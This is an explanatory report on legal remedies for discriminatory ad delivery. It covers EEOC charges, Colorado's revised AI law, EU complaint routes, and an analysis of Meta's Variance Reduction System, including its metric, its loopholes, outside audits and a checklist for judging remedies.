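Real Women in Trucking (2022), an association of women drivers, filed a charge with the EEOC on December 1, 2022, alleging that Meta systematically discriminates by gender and age when it delivers job advertisements. The charge is still pending. Filing is free and the EEOC can demand a company's records, so in principle a charge is a cheap way to get data. But in September 2025 the agency decided to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. The drivers' best hope at the EEOC is to show that Meta knowingly uses gender and age.

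A charge under Title VII must normally reach the EEOC within 180 days of the discrimination, or 300 days in states with their own anti-discrimination agency. A woman who never saw a vacancy is unlikely to learn of it in that time, so an organisation has a better chance if it challenges a practice that is still going on.

A person who was looking for the offer can sometimes sue. Samantha Liapes, who was 48, used Facebook to look for insurance and alleged that it kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and gender. In September 2023 a California appeals court let her case proceed under the state's civil rights law and held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook. Her claim was easier to trace to a decision than one only about how Facebook delivered the advertisements, because it was partly about advertisers who had chosen the age or gender of their audience.

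### State laws on algorithms

Colorado passed the best-known of these laws in 2024 but never put it into effect. CFO Dive reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the required annual impact assessment, which investigators could have requested as evidence.

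Colorado's new law requires firms to explain important decisions made with the help of AI. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this system to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. An explanation is useful to a refused applicant but probably not to someone like Alice, who never applied.

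Laws already in force elsewhere mostly concern jobs:

| Law | In force since | Does it help people who never saw the offer? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | 2023 | No. Employers must publish a yearly bias audit of hiring software, but it covers people who have applied |
| California's civil rights rules on automated decisions | October 2025 | Yes, in principle. They cover software that directs job advertisements to particular groups, and employers must keep the data for four years |
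| Illinois's HB 3773 | January 2026 | Perhaps. It bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, or zip codes as a proxy |

California's rules are the most useful of these to an investigator, because records kept for four years would still exist after most campaigns had ended. But the duty to keep them falls on employers, who don't have the platform's auction data.

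### What each route takes and what it can achieve

| Route | Who can start, and with what | Cost | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR access request | Anyone, about their own data | Free | A copy of the data and sometimes an explanation |
| Complaint to an EU data protection authority | The person concerned or, in some countries, an organisation acting alone | Free | An order to change, or a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
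| Dutch Institute or French Defender | A person or organisation, with facts that suggest discrimination | Free, apart from any experiment | A finding that does not bind the firm |
| Civil court in the EU | The person concerned or, where national law allows, an organisation | Lawyers and court fees, often including the other side's after a defeat | An injunction, sometimes damages |
| DSA data request | Approved researchers with a study plan | Staff time and secure storage | Data, but no remedy |
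| Consumer protection suit in the District of Columbia | A public interest organisation, with a plausible account of the practice | Lawyers, whose fees Meta may have to pay if it loses | An injunction, damages and civil penalties |
| EEOC charge | A worker or someone acting for them, before the deadline | Free | An investigation, a settlement or a lawsuit |

Claimants can win more easily in Europe with statistics gathered from outside the firm, because the firm then has to explain them. But the two equality bodies that ruled against Meta could not compel it to do anything. In a disparate-impact case, American claimants must prove that a particular practice caused the gap before the firm has to justify the practice. They also face higher costs, but they could learn through discovery how the system works, and a court can order the firm to change it.

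### Can individual rights deal with a harm that shows only in totals?

Critics of this approach argue that the law gives rights to individuals, while the harm shows only across a group. The earlier example supports them. The bank's loan advertisement reached 40% of the people targeted in group A and 25% of the 4,000 targeted in group B, so 3,000 people in group B never saw it. At group A's rate, 2,400 of them would have missed it anyway. The gap therefore accounts for 600 of the 3,000, and nobody can tell which 600. Each person has a one-in-five chance of being among them, which is far too low to prove a loss in court.

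The financial loss would also be too small to justify bringing the case. Of those 600 people, 60 would have applied and 30 would have got the loan. If each missed loan cost 500 dollars, the total loss would be 15,000 dollars, or 5 dollars for each of the 3,000.

The objection is right about compensation, but a court can order the bank or the platform to change the practice without knowing who the 600 are. It therefore matters a great deal whether an organisation can sue in its own name. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20, 2022), the Court of Justice allowed national laws that let consumer associations sue over data protection breaches without a mandate from anyone affected. A 2020 EU directive also requires member states to allow collective actions under many consumer laws, including the GDPR and the DSA. It does not list the equality directives, so an organisation bringing a discrimination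 claim still depends on national law.

A supervisor can examine everyone's data without waiting for a victim, and individual complaints can tell it where to look. In 2019, customers complained that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than men. New York's financial regulator obtained the issuing bank's records, ran a regression analysis and, in 2021, found no unlawful discrimination, as Chien and colleagues recount. For each complainant, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as credit score or missed payments. The complainants could not have analysed the bank's records themselves, but the regulator might not have investigated without their complaints.

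Regulators can also lose interest, as federal agencies in the United States have. Disclosure laws offer some protection against this, because outsiders can use the disclosed data whoever is in office. Chien and colleagues cite a class action over mortgages at Navy Federal Credit Union that relied on research using public lending data, though those data cover only people who applied.

The EU has tried to make its equality bodies less dependent on complainants. Two 2024 directives gave member states until June 19, 2026 to provide these bodies with adequate resources, the right to take part in court cases, and effective access to the documents they need to establish whether discrimination occurred. A body with those powers could ask a platform for its delivery records without waiting for campaigners to buy advertisements. It would still have to enforce that request against a company that, like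 Meta in the Dutch case, denies that the country has jurisdiction over it.

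## Correct the unequal delivery and check the result

A ruling or settlement helps people like Alice only if it changes which offers they see, and someone has to check that it does. The remedy with the fullest public record is the Variance Reduction System, which Meta built to end a housing case. In 2018 HUD filed a complaint about how Facebook let advertisers target housing ads and how it delivered them. The Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022, alleging disparate impact and also disparate treatment, because Meta's algorithms relied on users' protected characteristics.

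Meta denied wrongdoing and settled at once. It paid a penalty of 115,054 dollars, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act but a tiny sum for the company. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) mattered far more for requiring Meta, under a court's supervision, to make the audience that saw a housing advertisement more like the audience that could have seen it.

### What the system measures

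The system starts with the eligible audience, the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement of any kind in the previous 30 days. It then calculates three figures:

eligible ratio = advertisements of all kinds shown to the group's eligible members ÷ advertisements of all kinds shown to the whole eligible audience

delivery ratio = times this advertisement was shown to the group ÷ times it was shown to anyone

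variance = half the sum, over all groups, of the gap between eligible ratio and delivery ratio

Suppose the eligible ratio is 0.5 for both men and women, and the delivery ratio is 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. The variance (not the statistical measure of the same name) is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. The platform would have to move roughly a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

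The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more advertisements. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the men saw 300 advertisements each last month and the women 200, the eligible ratio is 60% men. A housing advertisement with 60% of its impressions going to men has a variance of zero. That is reasonable if the men spent more time online. But Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the research and advocacy group Upturn, that a fairness goal should not depend on what the platform delivered in the past.

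The variance can also be low when a small group faces a very large gap. Suppose Black users make up 12% of the eligible audience and get 2% of the impressions. The variance is only 10%, but the platform shows them the advertisement at about 15% of everyone else's rate. Even for two groups of equal size, a variance of 10% means a 40–60 split of impressions, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

Since Meta measures sex and race separately, it can miss a gap that affects a combination of the two. If an audience contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and the advertisement goes half to Black men and half to white women, both variances are zero even though no Black woman has seen it.

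### How the system changes bids

Meta's auction scores an advertisement by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a response and adding a quality score. The Variance Reduction System applies a multiplier to the bid. In the earlier auction, the bank's loan advertisement scored 0.25 for Alice and lost to a shoe advertisement that scored 0.30. A multiplier above 1.25 would win her slot. The loan advertisement scored 0.35 for Bob, and a multiplier below about 0.83 would make it lose his slot. Either change narrows a gap between their groups, but only the first shows the loan offer to someone who would otherwise have missed it.

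As a campaign runs, the system counts who has seen the advertisement, adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and calculates the variance. A machine-learning module then adjusts the bid for each possible viewer up or down. According to Imana and colleagues, the module uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance, without receiving the viewer's race or sex. It presumably has to pick up patterns that correlate with race and sex, so in effect it uses proxies to include people.

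Advertisers don't see the multiplier or its effect on their costs. The correction also takes a few hours to start, so a very short campaign could end before the correction has much effect.

### The targets and the official check

The settlement does not require every advertisement to have a low variance. It sets targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance is no higher than 10% or 5%. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) set out targets that rose in three stages during 2023. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, they were:

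| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The final targets are slightly lower if advertisements with as few as 300 impressions count too, and smaller ones have no target at all.

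Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from impression counts that Meta supplied, so the match shows that Meta's arithmetic is right, not that the counts are accurate. Guidehouse also ran Meta's method on invented data and found that the results are sensitive to the cut-off for inferring race and that the privacy noise can affect them. Meta's calculation leaves out some impressions, such as those shown to users of unknown sex. Guidehouse judged that none of this changed its verdict, but it ran no test advertisements and received no information on what the correction cost advertisers.

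### What an outside test found

Imana and colleagues could switch the system on and off from an ordinary advertiser's account, because Meta applies it to any advertisement that the advertiser labels as housing. Leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules, so they took advertisements that had nothing to do with housing and ran each one twice, with the label and without. This is a paired-ad audit with one advertisement instead of two, so any difference in delivery should come from the system.

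The experiment used six advertisements, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ran on three audiences to measure race and three to measure gender, making 36 pairs of advertisement and audience. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex, and each advertisement had a budget of 20 dollars over 24 hours.

| | Without the system | With the system |
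|---|---|---|
| Variance by race above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Variance by race below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

For gender there was little to correct, since the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

The design has two weak points. The two copies of an advertisement ran on separate lists so that they would not bid against each other, so they may have faced different competitors. The researchers also couldn't see the eligible ratio, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of the advertisements that ran with the system on, and those advertisements were bound to look close to their own average. However, the estimate was 42% Black, and a separate measurement of the people on their lists whom Meta had matched to accounts gave 43%.

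The system worked much less well outside housing. Meta applies it to job and credit advertisements voluntarily and without published targets. The researchers ran the hair product advertisement under each label on three audiences. Black users received 60% to 65% of the impressions with no label, 43% to 44% with the housing label, and 55% to 60% with a job or credit label. The test used only one advertisement, so it doesn't show how the system treats job advertisements in general. Meta had promised the same method for all three categories, but a court could enforce the result only in housing.

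With the system on, the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. Because the budget was fixed, the two figures measure nearly the same effect. A landlord whose 1,000 dollars would reach 20,000 people without the system would reach about 18,000 with it.

### Three ways to meet the targets and help nobody

The settlement's variance is calculated from impressions, not reach, which is the number of people who see an advertisement. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example in which a platform shows an advertisement for a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex has half the impressions, so the variance is zero, even though the advertisement has reached 100 men and only one woman. Measuring reach would close this loophole, and Meta already reports reach to advertisers.

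Coverage is measured by the number of advertisements, regardless of how many impressions each receives. Under the 81% target for race, Meta may leave 19% of housing advertisements uncorrected, and it can choose which. The researchers examined about 33,000 political advertisements from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% of the advertisements accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. If impressions are similarly concentrated in housing advertising, Meta could meet the target while leaving nearly four-fifths of them uncorrected. Under the 61% target for a variance of 5%, the uncorrected share could reach 90.3%.

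There is no evidence that Meta did this. The 20-dollar tests can't rule it out, because they covered only small campaigns. Guidehouse could have checked, since the data it had from Meta included the impressions for each advertisement.

The most serious loophole is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while nobody gains. In the earlier example of the bank's loan, the bank targeted 5,700 people in group A and 4,000 in group B, and one viewer in twenty ended up with a loan. There are several ways to make the rates equal:

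| | Group A sees it | Group B sees it | Loans that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2,280 (40%) | 1,000 (25%) | 164 |
| Levelling down | 1,425 (25%) | 1,000 (25%) | 121 |
| Same number of viewers, shared evenly | 1,927 (34%) | 1,353 (34%) | 164 |
| Levelling up | 2,280 (40%) | 1,600 (40%) | 194 |

The last three rows are equally good if judged only by the gap. Levelling up needs 18% more viewers, so either the bank or the platform has to pay for them.

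Some levelling down seems to have happened. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement with the system on. In a fifth pair, one group saw much less of it and the other did not gain as much. These counts come from a corrected version of the paper, after the researchers found an error in their figures for men. Six small pairs for one product are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the overall fall in reach.

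A settlement could forbid any reduction in the total audience. In simulations cited by Imana and colleagues, Baumann and colleagues found that corrections to ad delivery risk levelling down unless they include such a limit. Meta could also bear part of the cost, for example by charging less for a slot that an advertisement wins only because of the correction.

### Split the budget between groups

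A simpler remedy is to split the budget between groups. Imana and colleagues compared a 20-dollar campaign that used Meta's system with the combined results of four 5-dollar campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. So Meta's system costs more partly because of how Meta built it.

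Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, because one group may cost more to reach. To show an advertisement equally often to two groups, the advertiser needs

group's share of the budget = cost of showing it to that group ÷ sum of the costs for both groups

If a thousand impressions cost 50 dollars for men and 60 for women, a 600-dollar budget split evenly buys 6,000 impressions for men and 5,000 for women. Spending 273 dollars on men and 327 on women instead buys about 5,450 for each.

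The main obstacle is legal. Meta does not let advertisers of housing, jobs or credit choose an audience by gender, so they can't split their budgets this way. Meta could split the budgets for them, since it already divides budgets between audiences automatically. But aiming a campaign at one race requires classifying each viewer by race, and a US court might treat that as disparate treatment even if the purpose is to include people.

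### A state agency tries it on Google

Advertisers of public services have more freedom. Corpus and Koenecke worked with the state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency had two campaigns with the same settings, except that it set one to maximize clicks and the other to maximize conversions, meaning further clicks on useful links on the agency's website. Over 31 weeks, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the clicks campaign and 48.6% in the conversions campaign, excluding users whose gender Google had marked as unknown.

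Google can't aim a campaign at unknown users alone, and running one campaign for men and another for women would leave unknown users out. Including them in both campaigns would have made the agency bid against itself. So for six weeks in early 2025, the researchers ran the two campaigns side by side and included unknown users in only one at a time, alternating between the men's and the women's.

| Men's share | Original campaign | One gender plus unknown users | One gender only |
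|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, clicks campaign | 56.3% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Impressions, clicks campaign | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Impressions, conversions campaign | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke recommend including unknown users as a middle way between the original campaign and a strict split. This shifted the spending, but the evidence that it changed who saw the advertisement is weak, because the fall from 55.0% to 54.7% is well within the margin of error of about 1.4 points. At the scale of the original campaign, that fall would mean about 400 more women seeing the advertisement, compared with more than 4,000 under the strict split. The strict split, however, overcorrected the conversions campaign, so that it favoured men.

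The strict split also cost the most per impression, and the split with unknown users fell between it and the original campaign. This doesn't contradict the Facebook results, which came from a comparison with Meta's system, not with an uncorrected campaign. When the agency spent equally on campaigns for men and for women, men got 52.2% of the impressions, which implies that an impression shown to a woman cost about 10% more. By the same arithmetic, impressions shown to women had cost slightly less than those shown to men in the original campaign. Prices before a split are therefore a poor guide to prices after it, and the advertiser has to keep adjusting the budgets.

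Before splitting anything, an advertiser should try changing the campaign's goal. The agency's skew towards men was consistent only in the clicks campaign, and men clicked more often than women, so Google may have been delivering the clicks the agency asked for. The advertiser should also check for price limits. Google's advertising grants for non-profit organisations cap the price of a click at 2 dollars, which can keep an advertisement from whichever group costs more to reach.

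Online advertising is sometimes the wrong way to reach people. Georgia spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta advertisements for a health insurance programme and missed its enrolment target. Outside evaluators suggested working with public libraries and faith groups instead.

### Remove targeting options and publish the advertisements

Meta's settlement also dealt with ad targeting. Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president for civil rights, describes the existing limits on housing, job and credit advertisers in a company statement, *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*. Besides the limits on age and gender discussed earlier, these advertisers had to choose areas with a radius of at least 15 miles. A circle that size covers about 700 square miles, which is too large to single out one neighbourhood, but an advertiser can still centre it on a suburb 20 miles from the neighbourhoods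 it wants to avoid.

The Justice Department agreement barred housing advertisers from using any targeting option whose name describes a protected group or seems related to one, and gave the government 30 days to object to new options. This test would allow "motor racing" because the name doesn't refer to sex, even though far more men than women followed such pages in the earlier example. Removing options also takes away ways to correct a skew, such as running separate campaigns for men and women.

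Meta also agreed to keep active housing advertisements in a public library, where anyone can search by advertiser or place, and to tell users about the library. Austin adds that it includes job and credit advertisements in the United States, Canada and the EU. Someone looking for a flat can use the library to find advertisements that the algorithm never showed her.

A library does little for someone like Alice, who doesn't know that the cheap loan exists. In the bank's example, 3,420 people in group A and 3,000 in group B were in the audience but missed the advertisement. If 2% of them searched the library, about 68 people in group A and 60 in group B would find it, and the gap between the groups would barely change. Imana and colleagues suggest a more direct option: letting users switch off the platform's relevance predictions for housing, job and credit advertisements. That would help people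 who have never clicked on such an advertisement, though they would still have to find the setting.

### Does the system still run?

The settlement bound Meta only during its term, which ended on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department letter. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations ended with it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists that date as the end of oversight.

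No public source shows whether Meta has kept the system on since then. The official record ends long before the term did. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists no reviewer's report after December 2024, and prosecutors last changed their compliance page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), in January 2025. Corpus and Koenecke describe the system as running, but they finished their paper before June 27.

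Meta may or may not still use the system. It extended the system to jobs and credit when nobody could force it to, and it planned to add insurance and other financial products in 2025. But the system makes advertisements more expensive, no court now requires it, and HUD wants to delete its disparate-impact rule. An auditor who runs a paired test of housing advertisements today shouldn't assume that the system is correcting their delivery.

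An auditor could test whether the system still works by running the hair product advertisement again on three audiences, with and without the housing label, for about 120 dollars. If Black users again make up about 43% of the people who see the labelled copies and more than 60% of those who see the others, the system is still working. If both figures exceed 60%, Meta has probably turned it off or weakened it. The USC Information Sciences Institute's *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* provides the earlier data for comparison.

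### A checklist for judging a remedy

Several of these questions come from the minimum standards that Ebadolahi sets for a fair delivery system. They apply equally to a bank's new mailing list and a job site's new ranking.

1. Which offers and which groups does it cover? Ask about combinations of traits, and about traits with no target. Meta announced that its system would balance age as well, but the settlement's targets cover only sex and estimated race.
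2. What is the baseline? If the firm's own past decisions shaped it, ask for the result against an outside count of people who would qualify.
3. Does it count people? Ask for reach by group.
4. How badly can the smallest group do under the target? Work out the worst case that would still pass.
5. Did any group lose? Ask how many people in each group saw the offer before and after, at the same budget. A smaller gap with a smaller total is a warning.
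6. Which cases may the firm leave out? Ask for results by size of campaign, and for the share of all viewers whom the correction covers.
7. Who pays? Compare the cost per person reached before and after. If the advertiser pays without knowing it, some will respond by advertising less.
8. Did more people get the offer itself? Follow the groups through to applications and approvals, because people who see an advertisement for the first time may still drop out at a later stage.
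9. Can an outsider repeat the test without the firm's help? If not, ask who supplied the reviewer's data and who pays the reviewer.
10. When does the duty end? Ask for the last results before that date, and run the same test a few months after it.
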